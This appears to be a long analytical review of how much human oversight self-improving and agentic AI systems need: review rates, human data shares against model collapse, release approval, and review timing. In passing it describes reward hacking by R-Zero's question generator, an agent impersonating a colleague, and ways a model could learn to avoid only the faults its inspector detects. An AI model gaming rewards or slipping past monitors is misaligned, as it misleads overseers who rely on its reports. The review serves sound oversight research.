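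The average is also a problem because it combines two scores that are better when lower, attack success and harmfulness, with three that are better when higher. Shi and colleagues correct for this when they list the gains of individual models, but they don't say whether they did so in the sweep. Without a correction, a model that became safer against harmful requests would lose points.

The uncorrected average for AZR-Coder-7B rises from 34.96 without supervision to 35.42 with full review. That gain of 0.46 points is less than the 0.49 points by which a single case in the resistance test moves the average. If the average is corrected so that lower attack success and harmfulness raise it, the gain is 2.4 points, and 60% of it comes from the resistance test. For R-Zero-8B, the corrected gain is 8.7 points, and 90% of it comes from the resistance test.

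The results across review rates depend mostly on a test of 41 cases, so a difference of one or two cases could shift the peak from one review rate to the next. Shi and colleagues show no separate curve for attack success or for resistance, so the flattening applies to a mixture of skill and safety. The results also come from only two models, both trained mainly on tasks that a program can check, which is a narrow basis for a general recommendation.

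If the plateau is real, reviewing less often would save little time in this experiment but a great deal with human reviewers. A training step of R-Zero-8B took 17.4 minutes without the supervisor and 19.3 with it, although four of the server's eight processors were reserved for the supervisor. If people instead reviewed 64 tasks at each of 60 steps and commented on the four phases of each task that need comments, full review would take 15,360 comments, or 256 hours at one minute each. Reviewing at a rate of 0.3 would take about 77 hours.

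### Why a summary of common faults saturates early

Whatever the exact shape of the curve, one good reason to expect early saturation is that the way ANCHOR passes on its comments gives the supervisor several chances to look at the same task. If the supervisor decides independently whether to review each of the four commented phases, it sees at least part of 76% of the tasks at a review rate of 0.3 (1 − 0.7⁴), and 87% at a rate of 0.4. It will therefore usually catch a misunderstanding that runs through the plan, the reasoning and the output.

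Reviews soon find a common fault, even if it is visible in only one phase. In an illustrative batch of 64 tasks, a review rate of 0.3 gives about 19 reviews of that phase. By the detection formula for recurring faults, all 19 reviews miss a fault 1.4% of the time if it occurs in 20% of tasks, and about 83% of the time if it occurs in 1%. A fault missed in one step can still be found in the next. At a rate of only 0.1, six reviews miss the common fault 26% of the time in a single step, but the chance of missing it over five steps falls to about 0.1%. Once a warning about the fault is in the instructions, finding it again adds little.

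The rare fault is less likely to reach the summary. Even at full review of all 64 tasks, the supervisor finds no example in 53% of the batches. But the main obstacle comes after detection. The summary prompt instructs the model to look for patterns and list the most common issues, up to a fixed maximum. The prompt also includes only comments on programs that passed the verifier, so comments on a dangerous program that failed its test are left out.

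Suppose the summary mentions a fault only when the supervisor has noted it at least three times in a batch. A fault in 20% of tasks then reaches the summary 76% of the time at a review rate of 0.3 and 99% of the time at 0.6, so reviewing more steps than that adds almost nothing. A fault in 1% of tasks reaches the summary only about 3% of the time even at full review. Over 60 steps at a rate of 0.3, the supervisor would see this rare fault about eleven times, but almost never three times in the same batch. To make extra reviews help with rare dangers, a developer could have the supervisor report any serious fault directly, even if it appears only once, or count faults across batches.

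The supervisor's quality also matters here, because a fault it fails to recognise never becomes part of a pattern. To check the comments, Shi and colleagues gave 160 records from each of three training runs to another language model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and to a doctoral student who was not involved in the work. The student rated how relevant the comments were to safety, how useful they were and whether they gave away answers. Only GPT-5.3-Codex judged whether the comments were correct, and it rated 87% to 96% of them as correct.

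The benefit of orders to retry could follow a different curve from that of the summary. Each order concerns one piece of work, so a supervisor with constant accuracy would stop dangerous programs in proportion to the review rate, however rare they were. ANCHOR's safety tests consist of questions put to the model after training and do not count the dangerous programs that retries prevented. This benefit could therefore keep rising up to full review without appearing in the scores.

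## How much human data keeps a self-improving system from drifting?

ANCHOR's supervisor comments on work that a self-improving model has already produced. Developers can also add human-made examples to the model's training data, which takes much less human attention if they reuse the same examples for many rounds. How many examples they need depends on what goes wrong without them.

### How rare cases vanish

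Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 customer complaints, five of which report an allergic reaction. The model learns the frequency of each kind of complaint perfectly and writes 1,000 new ones. The company trains the next model only on these and repeats the process. The number of allergy complaints varies by chance from one generation to the next, and might go from five to three to four to one. If it reaches zero it stays there, because the next model's training data contains no such complaints.

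| Original frequency | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) describe how common patterns become more common and rare ones rarer with each round. If no real data is ever added, only one outcome is eventually left, and each outcome's chance of being the one left equals its original share. The company's loop therefore has a 99.5% chance of eventually losing all allergy complaints.

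Real models can lose rare cases faster than this, because common settings for generating text favour likely outputs. Developers may not notice, because a model can improve on common cases while getting worse on rare ones.

Human data can restore a type of case that the system has lost. If 100 of the 1,000 complaints in each generation are new ones from real customers, allergy complaints that have vanished have a 39% chance of returning in each generation. If the company instead reuses the same 100 old complaints, allergy complaints stay in every generation as long as at least one of the 100 is about an allergy. If none is, they never return once they vanish.

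### What a constant share of real data guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, analysed loops that reuse their original real data. In every generation, a share α of the training data is real and the newest model generates the rest. Suppose each generation adds a new error d, the distance between the data that a model learned from and the data that it produces. The next generation inherits only the share 1 − α of the error so far, because the rest of its data is real. After i generations, the accumulated error is at most

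d · [1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)^(i−1)] = d · [1 − (1 − α)^i] / α.

The table shows this total as a multiple of d.

| Real share α | After 5 generations | After 20 | After 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 1% | 4.9 | 18.2 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Any constant share of real data above zero stops the error from growing without limit. The upper limit is d/α, so raising the share from 1% to 2% lowers it from 100d to 50d, while raising it from 9% to 10% lowers it from about 11d to 10d. Each added percentage point helps less than the one before, and there is no critical share at which the loop suddenly becomes safe. The benefit also takes time to appear, with a 5% share removing about a tenth of the accumulated error over five generations and about four fifths over a hundred.

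This term is part of a bound on how much worse a learner does on real data than on the mixed data it trained on. If α stays constant and d shrinks as the data sets grow, the whole bound shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the loss from any single mistake is capped, and that changing one real example barely changes what the model produces, even many generations later. It also assumes that every generation adds about the same amount of error, which seems doubtful once a model has begun to deteriorate. Because the result is an upper bound, it does not prove that a loop with less real data will fail.

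A more basic difficulty for self-improving systems is that the theorem counts every departure from the original data as an error, even though a model that teaches itself mathematics is supposed to move on to problems that data did not contain. Staying close to human data protects the model's existing abilities, but it can also hold back the improvement that the developers wanted.

Some other theorems do involve a threshold. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that two models trained partly on each other's outputs settle into a stable state if the real share of each one's data exceeds some value τ. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to networks of models and finds that the amount of synthetic data for which stability can be guaranteed falls as the models influence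 one another more strongly. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that doesn't meet them may still become stable. A stable loop can also have lost much of its variety. Neither theorem gives developers a general figure such as 5%.

### One per cent and five per cent of a human data set

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured the effect of small amounts of human data on improvement itself. Their method, R-Few, builds on R-Zero, one of the loops in the ANCHOR experiments. The proposer, here called the challenger, writes questions, and the solver tries each one eight times. If p is the solver's success rate, the challenger earns

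1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetition, so it does best with questions that the solver gets right half the time. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, which means that the loop can reward a mistake the solver makes consistently.

R-Few gives its challenger between zero and five human examples before it generates a question, and trains its solver on both human and generated questions. A filter keeps only questions of medium difficulty, with success rates between 30% and 70%.

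The examples came from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. Yu and colleagues used a random 1% (2,320 items) or 5% (11,600 items). These percentages are shares of WebInstruct, not of the training data, so they don't correspond to α in the theorem. They also aren't review rates, because nobody reviewed the model's work during training.

The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each gain is the increase in score from the row above, divided by the increase in the percentage of WebInstruct used.

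| Share of WebInstruct | 4B score | 4B gain per point | 8B score | 8B gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (R-Zero) | 48.2 | – | 53.7 | – |
| 1% | 49.9 | 1.7 | 55.1 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 50.7 | 0.2 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| 100% (General-Reasoner) | 54.3 | 0.04 | 56.0 | −0.01 |

The gain per percentage point fell by a factor of eight for the smaller model and by a factor of three to four for the larger one. This is consistent with a power-law learning curve, but there is little evidence for any particular shape. The last row is not another point on the same curve, because other researchers trained General-Reasoner with a different method. Still, General-Reasoner beat R-Few by 3.6 points at the smaller size, which suggests that the smaller model could have learned from more human data.

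In R-Few, the step from 0% to 1% human data also added the difficulty filter and a short warm-up that teaches the challenger to follow its instructions. When Yu and colleagues removed the filter from the 8B model with 5% of the data, it lost 1.9 points in mathematics and 0.8 in general reasoning. Averaged over the nine tests, the loss was about 1.4 points, which equals the model's entire gain from the first 1%. Removing the warm-up lowered its score by about 1.5 points. The first human examples may therefore have contributed much less than they appear to in the table.

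The step from 1% to 5% is a cleaner comparison because the method stayed the same. But nearly two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from answering nine more questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with only 198 questions. A second training run could easily change that result.

The clearest sign that human examples reduce drift is in the questions the systems generate. In R-Zero, a measure of the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long. Yu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, since the added length made the questions harder without requiring deeper reasoning. In R-Few, which uses human examples, both variety and length stayed steady.

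Human examples from one subject also tended to help most in that subject. A developer who wants to preserve careful answers about medicines should probably include such answers among the human examples, although the experiment did not test this. The experiment measured only reasoning, so it doesn't show whether 1% or 5% of human data would keep a model safe.

A collection of documents can also serve as the anchor, in place of questions and answers written by people. SPICE, a loop that bases its questions on a large collection of documents, scored 51.4 with the 4B model and 55.4 with the 8B model, according to its developers. That is slightly better than R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct for the 4B model and slightly worse for the 8B model.

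### Code models that approve their own code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, studied a loop that made models worse. In each of five rounds, a code model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on the selected programs. They compared three policies.

- With no review, every program went into the training data.
- Fixed checks accepted programs that compiled, or programs that were long enough and not too repetitive.
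- In self-review, the model kept the quarter of its programs that it found most predictable or rated most strongly as "good".

Song and colleagues call the fixed checks "human-style", but no person reviewed any code. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a programming test. For the fixed checks and self-review, it gives the variant that did best on this test after five rounds.

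| Model | Start | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting point under every policy. Self-review did best for three of the four models, which counts against the conclusion that stable training needs outside verification. But in those three cases, its lead over the fixed checks was only four or five of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. On MBPP+, another programming test, self-reviewing models did worse than models with no review in three of the four cases. The experiment is strong evidence of decline, but it doesn't establish which filter is best.

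The theoretical argument against self-review is simple. If a model writes program c with probability p(c) and accepts it with probability r(c), the next model learns from the distribution

q(c) = p(c) · r(c) / Z,

where Z is the average acceptance rate. If the model comes to rate everything it is likely to write equally highly, r(c) is constant and equals Z, so q(c) = p(c). The review still takes place, but it no longer changes the training data. A compiler cannot drift in this way because its standard does not depend on the model.

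Compiling is a low standard, though. For Qwen2.5-Coder in the fifth round, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that passed an execution test from 33.4% to 89.8%. In a related analysis of 500 programs, 89.4% passed after ten rounds with the compile check, but this counted as passes the 78.0% of programs that stopped because a library was missing. Only 11.4% ran without error, and even those may not do what the user asked.

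The researchers also tried making 5% of the training data fresh, verified programs from outside the loop. After five rounds, the model retained 18% of its original score, compared with 25% when it trained only on its own programs that had passed an execution filter, and 36% with no filter. The scores varied considerably between rounds, so these results don't establish that the fresh data did harm. By Fu and colleagues' formula, a 5% share would remove only a tenth of the accumulated error in five generations, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

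R-Few improved its models with a small amount of human data, while Song and colleagues' loop deteriorated with a similar percentage, probably because the two loops rewarded different things. Song and colleagues trained their models to copy their own programs, and none of the filters tested whether a program solved its task. R-Few rewarded answers to questions of suitable difficulty, including human questions with known answers. Developers choosing a share of human data therefore need to consider how well the rest of the loop separates correct outputs from incorrect ones.

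### When people choose what the model learns from

People can also supervise a loop by choosing which of its outputs go into the next training set. Researchers call this human curation. Theorists usually model each choice with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips, extended to any number of outputs.

In a simple example, a model writes brief and detailed replies equally often. A person sees two random replies at a time, and when one is brief and the other detailed, she picks the detailed one 73% of the time. If each new model learns only from her choices, the share of detailed replies rises from 50% to 62% after one round, 72% after two, 93% after five, and more than 99% after ten.

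Curation has moved the model towards what people prefer on average, but it has also eliminated brief replies, which people preferred in 27% of direct comparisons. If brief replies matter in emergencies, the company would have to preserve them separately, for example by keeping a fixed set of them in the training data.

Earlier theoretical work found that more curation consistently improves the long-term alignment of a single model that trains only on its own outputs. Alignment here means the average value of the outputs to users. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail when two models learn from each other. Each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic data and curated synthetic data, and the synthetic data can come from either model. They analyze the long-run effect of slightly increasing one model's share of curated data.

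In an invented example that follows the process the theory describes, one model writes captions for pictures and another draws pictures from captions. The captioner's users like short captions, so more curation makes its captions shorter. The drawing model then learns from these shorter captions and leaves out details, and its plainer pictures become part of the captioner's training data. As a result, the captioner may describe detailed photographs worse than before.

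More curation helps if the resulting change still makes outputs more valuable to users after it has passed through both models. But the other model's response can reverse the change, in which case more curation lowers alignment in the curated model or the other one. Returns can therefore be negative even when every reviewer is attentive and chooses exactly what she prefers. The proof requires enough real data for the two models to stabilize, along with mathematical conditions that large neural networks generally don't meet. In experiments reported by Zhang and colleagues, more curation also did not always improve alignment.

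### A person approves each new version

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improvement loop in commercial use. The loop trains a 31-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service for a food-delivery business in seven regions.

1. The current model handles part of the real traffic.
2. An outside AI model inspects its conversations around the clock and looks for failures.
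3. The outside model works out whether the customer-service model or something else, such as a faulty tool or policy, caused each failure.
4. For the model's own failures, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and writes a correction, which a separate check must accept.
5. The customer-service model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correction.
6. The new version must score at least as well as the current one in simulated conversations, and do well enough in a live comparison with GPT-5.4.
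7. A person decides whether to release it.

Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed failures in offline tests fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy in the simulations rose from 93.0% to 94.1%. Customer satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it. These figures mostly measure service quality, although some failures, such as an unjustified refund, cause direct harm. They don't measure the effect of human approval, because every version needed it.

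Approval takes little human effort because one decision covers a whole version, however many conversations it handles. It also comes before release, so a person can stop a version that tests well but would do badly with real customers. Approval doesn't address failures in the version already in service, which customers experience before anyone inspects them.

A person who relies on the test results can't catch faults that the tests miss, and a rare fault may never appear in them. The rate of confirmed failures also understates the true rate, because the inspection examines only a limited number of suspicious conversations closely and doesn't count unresolved ones as failures. The same inspection supplies the training examples and scores new versions on separate cases, so a model could learn to avoid the faults that the inspection detects and keep the ones it misses. The rise in customer satisfaction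 is some evidence that the improvement was real, but customers may also be satisfied when they receive unjustified refunds.

A combined score can also hide a trade-off. The final version's reported score of 96.07 matches the simple average of its simulation accuracy and its share of conversations without a confirmed failure. If that is the rule, a version with confirmed failures in one percentage point more of its conversations could still pass if its simulation accuracy also rose by a point. An approver would notice the extra failures only by looking at the two numbers separately.

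Slow drift is harder to see because the offline tests compare each new version with the one before it. A small loss in something they don't measure, such as care with allergy complaints, could recur at every release without looking alarming. A company could make such a loss visible by keeping a fixed set of rare, serious cases and having the approver compare each candidate's answers with those of the first version.

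## When during a task should an agent stop for human review?

In CARE, the person who approves each new version makes one decision for thousands of conversations. An agent working on a single long task, such as building a website, can also stop partway through so that someone can correct a wrong guess before the agent does much work based on it. A person with time for three such reviews has to choose when to do them.

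### How error grows between reviews

Suppose an agent is writing a twelve-part training course for new cashiers. The manager who ordered it knows what she wants but has told the agent only some of it. The agent has a good idea of her wishes right after she comments on a draft, but it relies more on guesses with each part it then writes alone.

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, by An Luo and Jie Ding, models the ideal output as a random walk, in which the content of each part equals that of the previous part plus an unpredictable change with variance σ². If the agent learns the exact ideal content of one part from a review, its expected squared error r parts later is σ²r. At the next review, the agent also revises the parts it has written since the last one, which leaves a fraction κ of their error.

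A gap of d steps between reviews therefore contributes κσ²(1 + 2 + … + d), or κσ²d(d + 1)/2. With T steps and K evenly spaced reviews, the last of them at the end, every gap is T/K steps long and the total error is

K · (κσ²/2) · (T/K)(T/K + 1) = (κσ²/2) · T(T/K + 1).

For the twelve-part course, the part that depends on the number of reviews works out as follows.

| Reviews | Steps between reviews | T(T/K + 1) | Fall per extra review |
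|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 156 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 84 | 72 |
| 3 | 4 | 60 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 48 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| 12 | 1 | 24 | 2 |

Going from K to K + 1 reviews lowers the total by T²/[K(K + 1)], so returns diminish quickly even though the reviewer never tires. The total cannot fall below 24, because the agent always writes a part before anyone comments on it. Going from no reviews to one makes the most difference. In the same units, an unreviewed course has an error of 156/κ. If κ is 0.2, that is 780, and a single review at the end removes 624 of it.

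Bad timing can waste reviews. One review after each of parts 10, 11 and 12 leaves an error of 114, more than two evenly spaced reviews leave. Error accumulates fastest late in a long gap between reviews, so a review helps most when it splits the longest gap.

### Why later gaps may be longer

If every review takes the same effort, reviews should be spaced almost evenly. In the model, the gaps that end in a review should differ by at most one step. But later reviews can take more effort, as when a manager rereads the whole draft each time. Luo and Ding prove that in this case the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work goes on.

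Swapping two gaps shows why. Suppose the manager reviews the course after part 5 and again after part 7, leaving gaps of five and then two parts. If she moves the earlier review to part 2, the gaps become two and five. The total error stays the same because it depends only on the lengths of the gaps, but she reads two parts at the earlier review instead of five. The same swap reduces the reading in any schedule where a gap is shorter than the one before it. The theorem does not cover the parts after the last review, since nobody corrects them.

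The best times for reviews depend on κ and on η, the effort of reading one more part divided by σ². In a task with ten steps and three reviews, if reviews remove most of the error and reading takes little effort (κ = 0.2, η = 0.4), the best times are after steps 1, 4 and 9. If reviews remove less and reading takes more effort (κ = 0.7, η = 1.3), they are after steps 1, 3 and 6. Once η exceeds 7 − 2κ, there should be one review after each of the first three steps.

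If the reviewer reads only what is new, the argument for making later gaps longer no longer applies. With three reviews of a twelve-part course, the last at the end, she then reads twelve parts in total however she spaces the reviews, so equal gaps are best again. Programmers often review code this way, reading only the changes.

Another assumption in the model, which matters more for safety, is that the agent can revise everything it has done since the last review. This is reasonable for writing a draft but not for making a payment or deleting a database. A person has to review actions like these just before they happen, regardless of the schedule.

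### Three reviews at different times

Luo and Ding tested six review schedules on two kinds of task, each with ten steps. In the first experiment, an agent used only the title and abstract of each of 40 research papers to write its related-work section, one paragraph per step. The reviewer had the published section and told the agent what to change. A judge then scored the result from 1 to 10 for coverage and accuracy. In the second experiment, the agent built ten web pages, and the reviewer compared screenshots with a design document that the agent could not see. Language models played the agent, the reviewer and the judge in both experiments.

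The table gives average scores with their standard errors. For the papers, the amount of reading is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the reviewed drafts. For the web pages, it is the sum of the step numbers at which reviews took place.

| Reviews after steps | Papers: reading cost | Papers: score | Web pages: reading cost | Web pages: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
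| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

On the papers, three reviews added about one point to the score regardless of when they took place. The five schedules with reviews differed by at most 0.20 points, about the size of the standard errors. Timing did change the amount of reading. Reviews after the first three steps produced 82% of the best schedule's gain in score with 46% of its reading.

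Timing affected quality more clearly on the web pages. Pages reviewed after steps 1, 3 and 6 scored 1.5 points higher than pages reviewed after steps 1, 2 and 3, about four times the standard error of the difference. But they scored only 0.18 points higher than pages reviewed on a nearly even schedule (2, 5, 8), which could easily be chance. Pages on the nearly even schedule also scored higher than those on the other schedule with widening gaps (1, 4, 9). So the experiment supports starting reviews early and spreading them out, but it is weak evidence that the gaps should widen.

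Luo and Ding point out that the schedules with the best balance between quality and the amount of reading required all have gaps between reviews that never shrink, as the theorem predicts. This was a weak test, because four of the five schedules with reviews have this property, and only the fifth, with reviews after steps 7, 8 and 9, could have contradicted the theorem. In each experiment, the same model reviewed and judged the work, so an agent that followed the reviewer's advice may have scored well partly because its work matched that model's preferences.

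Both experiments measured the quality of the work, not safety. They also compared only zero reviews with three, so they can't show how quickly the benefit of extra reviews falls. The Cadence experiment did vary the interval between inspections. When its monitor inspected the work more often, it rescued more of the tasks that the agent had failed alone.

### Where failures begin

If most faults occur early, that is another reason to review early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the earliest fault that contributed to the failure in each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run.

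They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. A reviewer who looked at the run soon after the renaming could have saved nearly all of those turns.

The 18% figure probably exaggerates how early faults occur, because the annotator looked for the earliest one. If each failed run contained three such faults at random places, the median position of the earliest would be 21% of the way through, even though faults were no more common at the start. The sample also contains no successful runs, so we can't use it to estimate how often an early step looks wrong but turns out to be harmless.

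A review halfway through can still be useful. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A reviewer who checks the agent's claims against its own record could catch such faults late. But restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

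### Asking only when needed

A fixed review schedule interrupts an agent even when it is doing well. Robotics researchers have worked for years on methods that bring in a human when the robot needs help.

This work began with a problem that resembles the growth of error between reviews. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain it with a robot that learns to grasp by copying demonstrations. If the gripper drifts slightly off the object, the robot may reach a position that no demonstration covers, where its next move is likely to be wrong too. If the robot slips once in 1,000 steps on average and gets every later step wrong, it makes an average of about five wrong moves in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 if it could recover at once.

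DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, lets a robot act and asks an expert what it should do in the situations it reaches. The robot learns from these answers and tries again. In a later version, HG-DAgger, a person takes over when she sees trouble, so she has to watch the robot all the time.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot itself decides when to ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* trains several copies of the robot's control program on different samples of the human data. If the copies disagree about what to do, the situation is probably new. The robot also estimates its chance of completing the task from its current situation. It hands over control when novelty or the risk of failure is unusually high compared with past situations. It takes control back once its choices agree with the person's and the risk is low. The user sets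 the thresholds by choosing a target share of steps at which the robot may ask for help.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The target was to request help at 1% of steps, but novelty triggered requests at 1.15% and risk at another 0.79%, nearly twice the target in total. The table shows the average number of stops and human actions in successful training runs, and how often each robot later succeeded without help.

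| Method | Stops per run | Human actions per run | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger (robot asks) | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger (robot asks) | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger (robot asks) | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

SafeDAgger, which asks for help when it expects its action to differ from the person's, stopped most often and did no better than a robot trained on extra demonstrations. ThriftyDAgger stopped least often of the four and did best. Removing either its novelty test or its risk test reduced its successes to 49, so it needed both.

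However, ThriftyDAgger used more than twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger, and the extra data may explain some of its lead. Whether ThriftyDAgger saved effort depends on how long a person takes to switch between tasks. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a person as the number of stops times the sum of the switching time and the average length of an intervention. By that formula, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden than HG-DAgger only if each switch took at least as long as about 38 human actions. The formula leaves out the time an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching.

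That omission matters when one person supervises several robots. In a study with ten people, each supervising three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger completed 9.2 tasks on average with 7.9 stops, while HG-DAgger completed 5.1 with 10.6 stops. Participants also played a memory game whenever no robot needed them. They found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them 22 times.

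### Fewer corrections can still mean constant watching

Newer systems combine human corrections with trial and error. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which a robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises while an operator watches. The operator can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse, and does so often at first and less as the robot improves.

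Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The robot then inserted a computer's memory card in every test, compared with 29% of tests for a robot that only imitated people and had the same amount of human data. On a timing belt task, which took six hours of training, the success rates were 100% and 2%. These results show the value of combining corrections with practice, but they don't show that reducing corrections over time is the best schedule, because the comparison did not include a constant one.

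More intervention can even do harm. The developers warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success. The robot then overestimates how well its own actions work, especially early on, and training can become unstable. They found that the robot learned faster when operators made specific corrections and let it explore in between.

A fall in the number of corrections does not necessarily mean a fall in the review rate. An operator who watches every movement has a review rate of 1 even if she corrects nothing. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL because it still requires human attention throughout training. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains a second program to decide when to intervene and when to return control. Its measure of human effort counts only the steps that a person controls.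 A person can still override the system for safety, so someone may have to be present during steps that are not counted.

Agents built on language models can use both approaches at once. In *PILOT in the Loop* (2026), a worker agent pauses when it has a question, and a supervising model can also send unrequested guidance. This guidance takes effect only after the current turn, so it can come too late to stop a harmful command, although the supervisor can also abort the run. The system solved 71.6% of the command-line tasks, compared with 66.3% for the best single agent. No person took part, and the developers did not vary how often the supervisor stepped in.

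### Can an agent safely stop asking?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies tasks in which one mistake may be irreparable. At each step, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of completing the whole task safely. Regret is the mentor's chance of completing the task safely minus the agent's. The agent never observes the risks it takes, so it can learn only by asking the mentor.

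Unless the mentor's answer about one situation also helps in others, the agent would have to ask every time. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance D apart, using her choice for one in the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L · D, where L is a constant.

Even this is not enough in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when its mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose situations are points on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the safer of two actions varies unpredictably between sections. With L = 1, the risk from a wrong choice need not exceed 1 in 20,000 and can average 1 in 40,000. An agent that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions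 knows nothing about at least 90% of the sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 50,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's choices follow a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions. It then learns which rules match the mentor by asking occasionally at random, as in label-efficient prediction. It also asks when it is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor choose in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check makes each remaining mistake nearly harmless.

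Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps with a question then tend to zero as the task gets longer. If n numbers describe each situation, and T is the number of steps, the limit on the share of questions falls roughly as

T^(−1/(4n + 2)).

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the limit changes with n.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million steps with a question | How much longer the task must be to halve the share |
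|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 64 times |
| 2 | 25% | about 1,000 times |
| 5 | 53% | about 4 million times |
| 10 | 72% | about 4 trillion times |

The theorem therefore proves that an agent can in principle become self-sufficient, but it gives little reason to expect this within a realistic task. Describing a language-model agent's situation takes far more than ten numbers, because the situation includes everything the agent has read. However, real agents may need fewer questions than the theorem's upper limit.

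Several assumptions are also doubtful in practice. Two commands can look almost the same while one deletes a test database and the other deletes customers' records, so the agent needs a similarity measure that places them far apart. The mentor must always be available and follow one fixed rule. She must also almost never cause a catastrophe herself, because the theorem only guarantees that the agent becomes nearly as safe as she is. For some families of rules, the situations must also contain enough randomness, which an attacker who chooses the agent's inputs could remove.

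The proof also assumes that each step is scored separately and that the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward and whose actions permanently change what they can do later. With its method, total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

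### How often deployed agents stop

Organisations that already use agents mostly let them take only a few steps before a person intervenes. Between July and October 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of 60 respondents with an agent in production or a pilot, 68% said their agent runs for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Agents in research prototypes ran for considerably longer.

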